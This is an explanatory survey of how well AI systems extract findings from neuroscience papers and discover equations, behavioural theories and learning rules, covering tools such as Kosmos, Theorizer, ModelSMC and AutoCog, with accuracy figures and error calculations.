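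The 411 types are less than 5% of the total. For the rest, LLantia prompts a language model with the cell's connections and the known functions of other cells in its circuits to infer what the cell probably does. Yin and Cardona tested this on 488 cell types whose functions were already known, leaving the answer out of the prompt. They compared the model's descriptions with the published ones using embeddings, lists of numbers that let a computer measure how similar two texts are. The model's description of a cell was usually closer to the published description of that cell than to those of other cells. The median difference in similarity was 0.088, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This shows that the inferences contain real information, but the test doesn't measure how many are right.

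The model relied more on the evidence in the prompt than on its memory of what each cell does. Scores changed little when the researchers replaced all the cell names with dummy names, but 77% of the scores fell when they kept the name of the cell in question and removed the known functions of the other cells. The model still did fairly well from memory on famous cells.

Yin and Cardona also found one paper that appeared after the model's release and tested LoVPN, a cell type they had made an inference about. It reported that LoVPN responds more strongly to light after the fly's antennae are removed, and that silencing one of its input cells, LHPV6m1, improves visual learning. LLantia had inferred that LoVPN amplifies visual signals only when other senses are quiet, and had named LHPV6m1 as one of the inputs that suppress it. The match is striking, but one case isn't enough to estimate an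 error rate for 9,000 inferences.

### How often is an extracted fact right?

Finding the names of things is the easiest part of extraction. *STRUCTSENSE* (Chhetri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three fairly small language models and some older text-analysis programs to extract 8,882 names and terms from neuroscience papers and label each as a brain region, gene, method and so on. Depending on the model, 58 to 75% of the labels were correct. Accuracy was 99% for cell types and 94% for brain regions, but 83% for biological processes.

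About 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 errors had two simple causes: a helper program that applied labels meant for clinical text, and catch-all labels such as "other". Excluding these errors would raise the overall accuracy from 69% to about 89%. But no human-made answer key existed, so the researchers built one largely from labels on which at least 70% of the models agreed. If most of the models made the same mistake, the test could count it as correct.

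The system also has to work out what each name refers to. "Cortex", for example, can also mean a tissue in the stems and roots of plants. StructSense looks up each name in ontologies, which are standard lists of concepts and how they relate. In a separate test, its look-up service ranked the right concept first 62 to 82% of the time, depending on the settings. In one failure, it matched COCO, a collection of images for training computer vision, to the magnolia species *Magnolia coco*. StructSense discards any name that doesn't appear in the source text, which removes invented names but doesn't correct names it has misread.

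General models may also lack information about specialist names. *Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could identify which regions of the human brain are connected, but the model had little information about many areas on a detailed map of the cortex. The researchers split the map's 80-page supplement into 332 chunks so that the system could look up the relevant ones.

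Describing an algorithm requires relationships as well as names, and relationships are harder to extract. *Automatic target validation based on neuroscientific literature mining for tractography* (2025) used text-mining methods that predate today's language models to collect possible connections between brain regions. One method found over 100,000 and another over 460,000. An estimated 78% of the connections were right when compared with experimental data from the Allen Brain Atlas, but the researchers couldn't measure how many the system had missed. The connections are also between whole regions, while a description of a cortical algorithm would need to specify which cell types connect within a layer.

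The conditions of an experiment are even harder to extract. *MetaBeeAI* (Parkinson, Cerbone and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to extract three things from 924 papers on pesticides and bees: which species the experimenters tested, which pesticides they gave and at what dose, and whether they added any other stress, such as heat or a virus. A neuroscience experiment raises similar questions about the animal, the stimulus and the surrounding conditions. Experts rated a sample of the answers, giving an average of 7.0 stars for species, 6.2 for pesticides and 5.6 for other stresses. Two experts rating the same answer typically differed by about two stars.

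In one of the papers, the bees received only imidacloprid, but the model added a second pesticide. In another, the bees received one of two pesticides, but the model listed eight chemicals, five of them plant scents. *Writing science that humans and machines can read* (Parkinson, 2026), an essay by the project's leader in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes this as a recurring problem. Models don't reliably distinguish what a paper studies from what it only mentions, and they often pair a method with the wrong finding when a paper contains several experiments. Parkinson blames the format as much as the models, because scientists write papers as stories for human readers, with selective emphasis, and different fields use different words for the same idea.

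Some of these errors were easy to fix. Parkinson and colleagues rewrote the prompts to ask for specific names, show examples and tell the model what to write when information was missing. The answers improved significantly on four of five measures, and in the eight-chemical case, the new answer listed only the two correct pesticides. These results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because another language model did the scoring, the researchers had revised the prompts after studying errors on the same papers, and the experts saw the model's answer before writing their own. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but they can't recover a dose that the paper doesn't report.

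Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Processing the 924 papers cost $443.52, or 48 cents each. At that rate, a system could extract answers to three questions from each of the 100,000 papers in Byrnes's "neuroscience overhang" for about $48,000. Having experts check the answers would cost far more.

### What Kosmos found, and how much of it was right

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific developed with academic partners, analyses data as well as extracting findings from papers. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad research objective. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that either search the literature or write and run code to analyse the data. It stores summaries of their results in what its developers call a structured world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 36 literature searches and 166 data analyses. At the end, Kosmos writes three or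 four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. The experts didn't see the cited papers or the original code. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature, so the scores measure whether the statements were right, but not whether the citations supported them.

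| Type of statement | Share accurate | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis score matters most for finding a cortical algorithm, but it is also the least certain. It is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos did badly at synthesis because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noticed that it overstates its claims. A model could find the right papers and run the right analysis but still combine the findings badly.

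Kosmos's main neuroscience discovery concerns ageing. The entorhinal cortex, which connects the rest of the cortex with the hippocampus, is one of the first areas damaged in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why neurons in this area are vulnerable. Kosmos found that these neurons make less of an enzyme called a flippase as they age, and then checked whether related enzymes made up for the loss. They didn't, and nine of them also declined. Flippases keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of a cell's membrane. When this molecule appears on the outside, it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases and display this signal, and that microglia then eat them.

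The enzyme decline also appeared in human data from early-stage Alzheimer's and, to a lesser degree, in a second group's mouse data. This supports the pattern in gene activity, but showing that the decline causes microglia to eat the neurons would take an experiment. Kosmos did connect a measurement in neurons with published knowledge about a different type of cell, which the scientists who collected the data hadn't done.

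In another run, Kosmos received measurements of neurons from eight wiring diagrams across five species. It concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have few connections and a small number have many. It also suggested that this results from multiplicative growth, in which a neuron's gains are proportional to its size. A preprint had already reached both conclusions, but Kosmos didn't open it, and the result held when the researchers repeated the run with models trained before the preprint appeared. However, one statistical test wrongly rejected the similarity between species, and some fits gave impossible averages, which the researchers left out when comparing the results with the preprint.

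Both discoveries started from a dataset that scientists had cleaned and labelled, and Kosmos can't fetch public datasets. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of what a system could do with papers alone. Separate runs don't always reach the same discoveries, and the wording of the objective affects what a run investigates. Seven academic groups estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their work, but a person still has to check which of its claims are true. Each discovery in a report typically rests on 25 claims, and at 79.4% accuracy about five of them would be wrong.

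### Building theories from papers and testing them on later ones

Kosmos answers questions about a dataset. Theorizer tries to extract general laws from the literature itself, which is closer to what a search for a cortical algorithm would need. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested Theorizer on research about AI and language processing.

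Given a question, Theorizer finds up to 100 papers and writes an extraction schema, a form listing the variables and results relevant to a theory that answers it. An inexpensive model fills in the form for each paper. A stronger model then reads all the forms, proposes theories, checks them for inconsistencies and weak evidence, and revises them. Each theory usually has only one or two laws. A law states a relationship such as "A increases B", the conditions under which it should hold, and the evidence for it. The conditions would be vital for a learning rule, since a connection may strengthen under one pattern of activity and weaken under another.

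New experiments on thousands of theories would have been too expensive, so Jansen and colleagues used papers from the following months as the test. Theorizer could read work published up to June 2025. For each law, a language model wrote about five predictions, along with what an experiment would have to measure to count as a test. The system then searched for papers from July to December 2025, and a model judged whether each one supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The score for a prediction is

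precision = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

and a law's score is the average over those of its predictions that at least one paper tested. If three papers support a prediction and one contradicts it, its precision is 0.75. Papers with no bearing on it don't count.

The researchers also varied whether they asked for theories likely to be accurate or likely to be new, and whether the model read papers or relied on its memory.

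| Aim | Source | Precision | Laws that any later paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory only | 0.88 | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 0.90 | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory only | 0.34 | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 0.61 | 16% |

Reading the papers raised precision from 0.34 to 0.61 when the aim was novelty, but hardly helped when the aim was accuracy. The model probably already knew the main regularities in the field, and safe laws tend to come true. The gain for novel laws is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn something from a collection of papers that it couldn't have produced from memory. The novelty result is also more relevant to the cortex, where the familiar theories haven't worked.

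The 0.61 may be too high, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so some failed predictions may never have been published. It also covers only the 16% of novel laws that somebody tested. The model was overconfident about the novel laws, giving those based on papers a 76% chance of being true. In neuroscience, where experiments take longer, six months of papers would probably test even fewer laws. Jansen and colleagues limit their method to fields whose papers are mostly free to download, so a neuroscience version would face the same paywalls as LLantia.

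### How errors add up

Suppose that a theory of the cortex rests on 20 statements from the literature, and that each has an 80% chance of being right. This is close to the accuracy of Kosmos's literature statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. On average 16 would be right and four wrong, with nothing to show which four. For an even chance of getting all 20 right, each statement would have to be 96.6% reliable.

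Errors may not be independent. If every mistake had the same cause, the statements would all be right or all be wrong, and the theory would have an 80% chance of being right. The real chance is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent errors. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A slightly wrong learning speed may only slow the program down, while a wrong sign could stop it from learning.

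Cross-checking helps a great deal. Suppose that several studies have addressed each statement, that each study gives a yes-or-no answer with an 80% chance of being right, and that the system goes with the majority. With three studies, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

| Independent studies per statement | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that all 20 statements are right |
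|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 11% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 7 | 97% | 51% |

Disagreement between studies is useful too. With two studies per statement, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so the chance that every one of the 20 statements has at least one correct study is 44% (0.96²⁰). The studies would disagree on about six statements. A system could leave those six open and write a program for each combination of answers, which makes 2⁶ = 64 programs. If there were a reliable way to test the programs, this would raise the chance of getting all 20 statements right from 1% to 44%. Program search, in which a computer writes and scores many candidates, suits this problem.

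The calculation depends on the studies being independent, and often they aren't. Three reviews that cite the same experiment count as one study. Asking a model to read the same paper three times may catch a careless misreading, but not an error in the experiment. Using three different models doesn't fully solve this either, since the models in BrainBench tended to fail on the same questions. If every available study shares the same mistake for one statement in ten, cross-checking can't make a statement more than 90% reliable, and the chance of getting all 20 right can't rise above about 12%.

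For example, when a researcher measures a neuron's voltage through a glass pipette, a small extra voltage arises where the fluid in the pipette meets the fluid around the cell. According to The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, this shifts the measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts, some labs correct for it and others don't, and papers often omit this detail. If two labs both skip the correction, their results will agree but both will be wrong. If only one lab corrects, their results will seem to disagree even though both recorded the cell well.

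A system can sometimes correct for such differences if it extracts the methods along with the findings. The same essay describes how Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues modelled the effects of recording methods across thousands of published reports. This raised their accuracy in matching new recordings to known types of neuron from 48% to 81%. But Parkinson found that models do badly at matching methods to findings.

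Parkinson proposes that every paper come with a machine-readable summary of what the researchers studied, how they tested it and the main numerical results. A language model would draft the summary, and the researchers would correct it. The Transmitter's *How to use artificial intelligence to strengthen scientific processes and scholarly output* goes further and calls for a shared store that links claims directly to data and includes failed experiments. Either would make new research much easier to cross-check. But many of the researchers behind the decades of papers already in print have retired or died, and there may be nobody left who knows whether they corrected their voltage measurements.

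## Have AI systems discovered new equations or learning rules for the brain?

AI systems have found new equations for neurons and for behaviour, but they have made much less progress on learning rules. In 2025, a language model took 45 minutes to find a better equation for how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to stripes at different angles. Two systems from 2026 ran their own experiments on people and produced theories that predicted choices better than the published theories they started from. A 2026 search for learning rules used neither a language model nor brain data, and its main test was on a network with 784 connections.

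All of these systems can check their ideas automatically, so a wrong equation gets a low score and does little further harm. Kosmos can't check its ideas this way when it combines findings from papers.

### How program search works

Scientists usually choose the form of an equation themselves and let a computer estimate the numbers in it, called parameters. *Neural population models for EEG*, a paper on modelling brain waves, contrasts this with equation discovery, in which the computer looks for the form as well. It adds that neuroscientists have made relatively little use of the approach. Program search is a version of equation discovery in which a language model writes the candidates as short programs:

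1. People choose the data, write a starting program and fix the scoring function, which the language model can't change.
2. The computer assembles a prompt that describes the task and includes the code and scores of some earlier programs.
3. The language model writes a new program that is meant to score higher.
4. The computer adjusts the new program's parameters to fit the data, then calculates its score.
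5. The best programs go into later prompts, and the worst drop out.
6. The loop returns to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

Step 4 includes a smaller search for the best numbers to use in each equation. If a program predicts that a neuron's response is a · x + b, a separate routine finds the best a and b before the program is scored. Otherwise, a good equation could score poorly because the language model supplied bad numbers.

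Older methods build equations at random or from a fixed menu of terms, and often have to test tens of thousands of them. A language model may need far fewer attempts because it has read about a great many equations. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, offer a way to separate what this reading contributes from what the scoring function does. They treat the search as an application of Bayes' rule:

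p(m | x) ∝ p(x | m) · p(m)

Here m is a candidate model, x is the data, and p(m | x) is the probability that m is right given the data. The last term, p(m), is how likely the language model is to write m, which depends on its training and its prompt. The scoring function supplies p(x | m), the probability of the data if m is right. Suppose the language model writes candidate A ten times as often as candidate B, but the data are a thousand times more probable under B. Then B is a hundred times more probable than A given the data. But if the language model would never write B, p(B) is zero, and B's probability stays zero whatever the data.

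### A sharper peak in the mouse visual cortex

When a mouse looks at moving stripes, a neuron in its primary visual cortex (V1) responds most strongly to stripes at one angle and less as they rotate away from it. The neuron's tuning curve plots its response against the angle. The standard equation for this curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The full version has two peaks because stripes at one angle can drift in either of two opposite directions.

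This equation fits single neurons fairly well but mispredicts the activity of the population as a whole. As the stripes rotate, the combined activity of thousands of neurons changes, and the dimensionality of the code is the number of independent patterns needed to describe those changes. In recordings, the variation along the nth pattern falls roughly as 1/n⁴, so even the later patterns carry some signal. Gaussian tuning curves predict a much faster fall, with almost no variation left in the later patterns.

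The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* recounts how one lab used a program search to tackle this puzzle, with results reported in *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, a preprint by Tilbury, Harris and colleagues. A language model wrote Python programs that predicted a neuron's response from the angle of the stripes, and a fixed test scored how well each program fitted recordings of single neurons. The prompts included images of plots showing where earlier equations had missed the data. The run tried a few hundred equations for $8.25, or about three cents each.

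For a single peak, and leaving out some smaller changes, the standard equation and the new one are

standard: r(θ) = A · exp(−|θ/σ|²)

new: r(θ) = A · exp(−|θ/σ|ᵖ)

where r is the response, θ is the distance from the neuron's preferred angle, A is the height of the peak and σ sets its width. The new equation replaces the fixed exponent 2 with a parameter p, which controls how sharp the peak is. Scientists in other fields know this function as the stretched exponential. Most V1 neurons turned out to have a p close to 1. At a tenth of a width from the preferred angle, the response has dropped by 1% if p is 2 but by nearly 10% if p is 1.

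This small change solves the population puzzle, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that all the neurons have the same tuning curve but different preferred angles, spread evenly. Any curve is a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. In this population, each wave frequency produces its own independent patterns of activity, and the variance along them is proportional to the square of that wave's amplitude in the tuning curve. So the dimensionality depends on how quickly the amplitudes shrink as the frequency k rises. If σ is the unit of angle, and the curve is narrow enough to treat the circle of angles as a line, the variances are

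Gaussian (p = 2): proportional to exp(−k²/2)

sharp peak (p = 1): proportional to 1/(1 + k²)²

| Frequency k | Variance for a Gaussian | Variance for a sharp peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0001 |

Low-frequency waves are enough to build a smooth peak, but a peak with a sharp corner also needs high-frequency waves. At high frequencies, 1/(1 + k²)² is close to 1/k⁴, which matches the recordings. In a social media thread about the work, Harris (2025) gives the general decay exponent as 2(p + 1) for any p below 2.

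The accounts differ on when the peak becomes sharp. The Transmitter puts the threshold at p = 1, while *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, a conference abstract on the same work, puts it at 2. Both thresholds make sense. Below 1, the peak is a visible spike. Between 1 and 2, it looks rounded, but its curvature is infinite at the top, which is enough for the slower fall.

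According to the abstract, this code might also help a mouse tell very similar angles apart. In simulations, a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity could do this when the tuning curves were sharp, but not when they were smooth, however large the weights. The equation also fitted head-direction cells in the thalamus, which respond to the direction an animal is facing.

The improved fit to single neurons would be weak evidence on its own, because it was modest and an equation with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as the version without it. The population result is much stronger evidence because the search did not score equations on dimensionality. It could have found an equation that fitted each neuron better but predicted the wrong dimensionality for the population.

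People did most of the scientific work around the equation. They noticed the puzzle, chose and cleaned the data, designed the scoring function and recognised why the answer mattered. They then proved the link between sharp peaks and dimensionality and modelled what the code is good for. They already knew that no smooth curve could work, but didn't tell the language model. Harris says people could have come up with the equation themselves, but didn't.

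The literature contributed a function that other sciences already used. This resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's, except that the language model drew on its training instead of searching for papers. The scoring function then selected the equation over several hundred others. The equation is still far from a cortical algorithm, because it describes how an adult neuron responds, not how its connections formed. It could help test one, though, since a program meant to learn as V1 does should end up with tuning curves whose p is close to 1.

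### Adding ion channels to a model neuron

Wahl and colleagues applied program search to the internal machinery of a neuron, which the tuning equation does not describe. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. They started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for how electrical currents through a cell's membrane produce spikes. Their version had sodium, potassium and leak currents and eight parameters. They asked the language model to add whatever channels would make the simulated voltage more closely resemble ten real recordings.

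Their method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs. In each round it may discard improbable programs and duplicate probable ones. Then it leaves some as they are and has the language model revise the others, with their earlier versions and some written feedback in the prompt. The score for each program is

p(x | m) = ∫ p(θ) · p(x | m, θ) dθ

where θ now stands for the program's parameters. In words, the score averages the fit over all plausible parameter values instead of taking the best one. Suppose that program A gives the data a probability of 0.9, but only for 1% of plausible settings, and zero for the rest. Program B gives them 0.3 for half of the settings. A's average is 0.009 and B's is 0.15, so B wins even though A has the better best fit. This guards against programs that fit only because someone tuned them very finely.

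In nine of ten runs, the top-ranked addition was the M-type potassium current, a slow current that makes a neuron fire less often as it keeps firing. Several other channels worked about equally well as a second addition, and the recordings weren't enough to determine which was right. The agreement between runs is reassuring, but neuroscientists had known about the M-type current for decades. The language model provided a list of known channels, and channels were selected from it using the data.

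A second test used a model of how the kidneys regulate potassium. Wahl and colleagues removed the part that describes the hormone aldosterone and asked the system to replace it, using measurements from four diets at five time points each. Every run produced a mechanism much like the original. The original was published in 2022, so the language model may have read it, which would make this result from so little data less impressive.

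Keeping a population of programs didn't improve the scores. On the neuron task, where lower is better, a stripped-down version that revised one program at a time reached a median of 243, compared with 256 for the full method and 255 for a rival based on FunSearch, Google DeepMind's program search system. The stripped-down version also did best on the kidney task and on a simulated epidemic. The population does let researchers see alternatives, since a single winning program wouldn't show that three other channels explain the recordings just as well.

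Three of the researchers have since described this work for a wider audience in *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), an article that Anthropic published in November. They divide the work into constraining models with data, building them and interpreting them. Anthropic supports their research through its AI for Science programme. The tests on neurons and kidneys mostly concern the first two steps. Programs may become harder to interpret as they get longer, and some that ModelSMC explores already run to hundreds of lines.

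### Theories of how people and animals choose

Behaviour is easier to measure than a brain circuit, and researchers already write many theories of it as programs. Some of these are learning rules too, although they concern choices instead of connections. A standard one for learning from rewards is

V ← V + α · (r − V)

where V is how much the learner expects to gain from an option, r is the reward it just received and α is the speed of learning. If V is 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.2, the new V is 0.6.

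Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior*, used FunSearch to look for better rules of this type. They had data from three species, including humans and rats, on tasks where the learner repeatedly chooses between options and finds out whether each choice was rewarded. For each species, the best programs predicted choices more accurately than the best model people had devised.

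The researchers compared the programs with a neural network trained on the same choices to see how much room for improvement remained. Such a network can pick up almost any regularity but gives no readable theory. An abstract of the study reports that the network did significantly better than the programs, but *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread by one of the researchers, reports that the two performed about equally well. If the abstract is right, the choices contain regularities that none of the discovered rules capture. The thread also reports that repeated searches produced quite different programs with very similar accuracy, so high accuracy didn't single out one mechanism.

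One way to choose between such programs is to run an experiment for which they predict different results. Two systems from 2026 do this automatically, recruiting participants online.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to study why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. A fair coin produces HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH equally often, but most people find the second more random. The system began with simplified versions of four theories from the literature. Its agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then worked in two loops. In the outer loop, one agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the system chose the pairs expected to best distinguish the current theories. Other agents built the online experiment and collected people's answers. In the inner loop, a critic agent looked for patterns in the answers that the best theory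 failed to reproduce, and a theorist agent wrote new programs to reproduce them.

The researchers ran the process three times. Each run had three rounds of 40 participants, and collecting the data for each round took less than an hour. Every run produced a theory that beat the four original theories, although one beat them only slightly. On the combined data, the best new theory explained 66% of the variation between pairs of sequences, and the best original theory explained 56%. Because people are inconsistent, no theory could explain more than about 80%, so the new theory achieved 83% of that maximum and the original about 70%.

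According to the winning theory, people compare a sequence's share of heads and rate of alternation with those of a mental prototype. One of the four original theories used the same idea. The new version has an adjustable exponent that sets how heavily large departures from the prototype count, and its fitted value is 1.35. The three runs ended with theories that describe quite different mental processes but make similar predictions.

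The second system, AutoCog, concerns choices between products that several experts have rated. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, gave it two established theories. In "take the best", people follow the most reliable expert who has a preference. In "weighted additive", they add up the ratings, giving more weight to more reliable experts. In each of five cycles, language-model agents designed experiments where the current theories disagreed, tested them on 50 new people and replaced or revised the weaker theory. One of the resulting theories gives each option the value

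Σ vᵢᵞ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the rating from expert i, vᵢ is that expert's reliability and γ is a number that varies between people. Suppose that three experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The first recommends product A, and the other two recommend product B.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B, by counting experts |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | B, by weighing them |
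| 3 | 0.73 | 0.56 | A, because the best expert dominates |

A single exponent connects theories that psychologists had treated as rivals. Over the five cycles, the typical error in predicting the share of people who would choose an option fell from about 30 percentage points to about 10.

When the ratings could take more than two values, AutoCog also proposed that people become less sensitive as ratings get higher, so that the step from 4 to 5 matters less than the step from 1 to 2. Jagadish and colleagues tested this in a new study with predictions registered in advance, and the results supported it. This is better evidence than any fit to existing data, because nobody could adjust the theory after seeing the results. Economists have long had a similar idea about money, so AutoCog may again have applied a familiar function to a new problem.

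In all three studies, people chose the task and limited what a theory could look like, and the literature provided the standard that new theories had to beat. Behavioural data determined which theories were kept. The studies are limited as steps towards a cortical algorithm because a rule that predicts whether a rat goes left or right may describe the combined effect of its cortex, basal ganglia and much else, and doesn't identify which neurons carry it out.

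### Rules for changing connections

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) surveys how scientists use language models that reason step by step. It lists finding learning rules for connections between neurons as a task these models had not yet attempted. Researchers have instead searched for such rules with evolutionary algorithms and other optimisation methods. According to the survey, the task is hard for language models because it combines mathematical reasoning about equations with biological constraints and experimental data.

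Artificial neural networks mostly learn by backpropagation. After each batch of examples, the computer passes information about the error backwards through every layer and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this, since a connection would need information from distant parts of the network, so they look for local rules, which use only information available nearby. Most earlier automatic searches for learning rules trained a small neural network to calculate the updates, so even a successful rule was hard to interpret.

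Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, look for rules in the form of equations. For a network with three layers, their method works like this:

1. For each layer, list the quantities that one can build by multiplying together up to four inputs, outputs and connection strengths from that layer and its near neighbours. The main version has 88 of these terms.
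2. Give each term a coefficient, starting at zero. The weighted sum of its terms is the layer's local loss, and the layer learns by changing its connections to reduce it.
3. Train 512 copies of the network with these local losses, each from a different random start.
4. Measure how badly the worst 64 copies do on the real task, and adjust the coefficients so that they would have done better.
5. Repeat a few thousand times.

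A simplified example shows how such terms become a learning rule. Suppose that a layer with inputs x, connection strengths W and outputs y = Wx has the local loss

L = −(a/2) · ‖Wx‖² + (b/2) · ‖W‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of squares. Reducing L a little at a time changes the connection from input j to output i by

Δwᵢⱼ = η · (a · yᵢ · xⱼ − b · wᵢⱼ)

The first part is Hebb's rule, and the second pulls every connection back towards zero. The real search found both kinds of term for the first layer, along with terms that depend on the second layer's activity. Perin and colleagues suggest that these additional terms let the first layer adapt to what the second layer has learned, as a partial substitute for backpropagation.

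They tested the rules on small tasks. In the first, the network had to recognise handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels, after learning its rules on other digits. For comparison, they trained networks with backpropagation, both in full and with the early layers frozen at their random starting values.

| Task | Early layers frozen | Discovered rules | Full backpropagation | Share of the gap closed |
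|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits (accuracy) | 63% | 67% | 71% | 50% |
| Reconstructing digits (error) | 3.35 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 70% |
| Matching altered copies of a digit (error) | 22.47 | 17.11 | 5.50 | 32% |

In the first task, the second and third layers had direct access to the correct answers. Only the first layer lacked it, so the gain over frozen layers, from 63% to 67%, is the best measure of what its new rule achieved. But fixing the first layer to the digits' principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, gave 68% accuracy. A 1989 version of Hebb's rule can learn these components by itself, so on this task the search didn't improve on what people had already found.

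The rules also worked on pictures of clothing, though somewhat less well, and partly transferred to a network with a wider first layer. In principle, one could therefore save compute by discovering a rule on a small network and using it on a large one, but training became less stable even with this modest increase in size.

The literature affected this search only through its designers, who had noticed that many classic learning rules are simple polynomials and so limited the terms to those. Candidate rules were scored only on success at the task, not on whether real neurons use them. The tuning-curve search fitted real neurons but learned no task, whereas a cortical algorithm would have to do both.

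Scoring a learning rule also takes much more computation than scoring a tuning curve, because it means training a network with the rule, preferably many times from different starting points, rather than fitting a few parameters. If the training runs lengthened steadily from 1 step to 500, as the schedule for the digit task suggests, the search would have needed over half a billion training steps for a network with 784 connections.

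### How much did the language models' reading help?

Program search can succeed because the language model proposes good candidates or because the scoring function selects well among them. A few experiments varied the information given to the model. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues found that prompts with details of the data and a suggestion to use reward learning led to better programs than uninformative prompts did. Wahl and colleagues shortened their prompt for the neuron task and saw no clear drop in the score. These results are compatible, since any recent language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the Hodgkin–Huxley model and may not need that information in the prompt.

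A more revealing test is whether a system can recover unusual strategies. Jagadish and colleagues simulated participants who followed such strategies, and AutoCog recovered several, including alternating between options and following the least reliable expert. It had more trouble with relying on a single expert and going against the majority, and needed 20 cycles instead of five to get close. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards established theories. Prystawski and colleagues found the opposite with AUTO-PSYCH, which recovered implausible theories better than real ones. One of the implausible theories was that coin flips look more random when more of them are heads. They suspect that these theories were easier to recover because they were simple. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because relying on a single expert is also simple and AutoCog had trouble recovering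 it.

AutoCog's tests also distinguished between predicting behaviour and finding the mechanism behind it. On noise-free data generated by well-known strategies, its best theories predicted choices about as well as the true strategy did. But another language model rated how closely the theories' mechanisms matched the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was only 0.70.

Most of the discoveries so far change a known equation in one or two places. The new tuning equation makes a fixed exponent adjustable, AutoCog and AUTO-PSYCH each found a theory with an adjustable exponent, and ModelSMC added a known current to a standard neuron model. Wahl and colleagues assume that language models can do roughly this. Their method can find the right model only if the language model has some chance of writing it. They assume this holds for models that are common in the literature, combinations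 of these and "moderate extrapolations thereof", but they can't prove it. Program search might find the cortical algorithm if it is a new combination of published ideas, but this would be much harder if the algorithm depends on an idea unlike anything in print.

Even a new combination could be impractical to find if its parts work only together. Suppose the algorithm differs from the best existing theory in five places, and the language model has a 1 in 50 chance of proposing each correct change. If each correct change raises the score by itself, the loop can find them one after another in about 5 × 50 = 250 programs. At three cents each, that costs $7.50. If the score rises only when all five are in place, the loop needs about 50⁵, or 312 million, programs, which cost over $9 million, not counting the training needed to test each learning rule. The search for the tuning equation was an easy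 case because changing one exponent was enough to improve the fit.

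## Do published papers contain enough to determine the cortical algorithm?

Published papers probably don't contain enough by themselves to determine the cortical algorithm. They describe much of the cortex's architecture and rule out many theories, but they contain few measurements of how connections change while an animal learns, and a large share of their findings may be false. Better searching can't supply measurements that nobody has taken. Still, some well-informed people think neuroscientists already know enough, and that the hard part is putting it together.

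### Scattered findings or a missing discovery?

Two people on an online forum set out the main disagreement. Both expected AI to gain a great deal from the study of mammalian brains, but the first doubted that the crucial knowledge exists yet. This person estimated that Tesla's driving software needs over 10,000 times as much data as a human learner, probably because brains learn in some way that nobody has described. This person proposed finding it by mapping a small mammal's brain and watching connections form as an animal learns.

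The second, who had studied neuroscience and its implications for AI for twenty years, replied that researchers already know enough about mammalian brains, at least about the features that all members of a species share. On this view, the remaining work is to understand findings scattered over tens of thousands of papers and to build efficient simulations that keep only the critical details. The optimist expected language models to help a lot with both.

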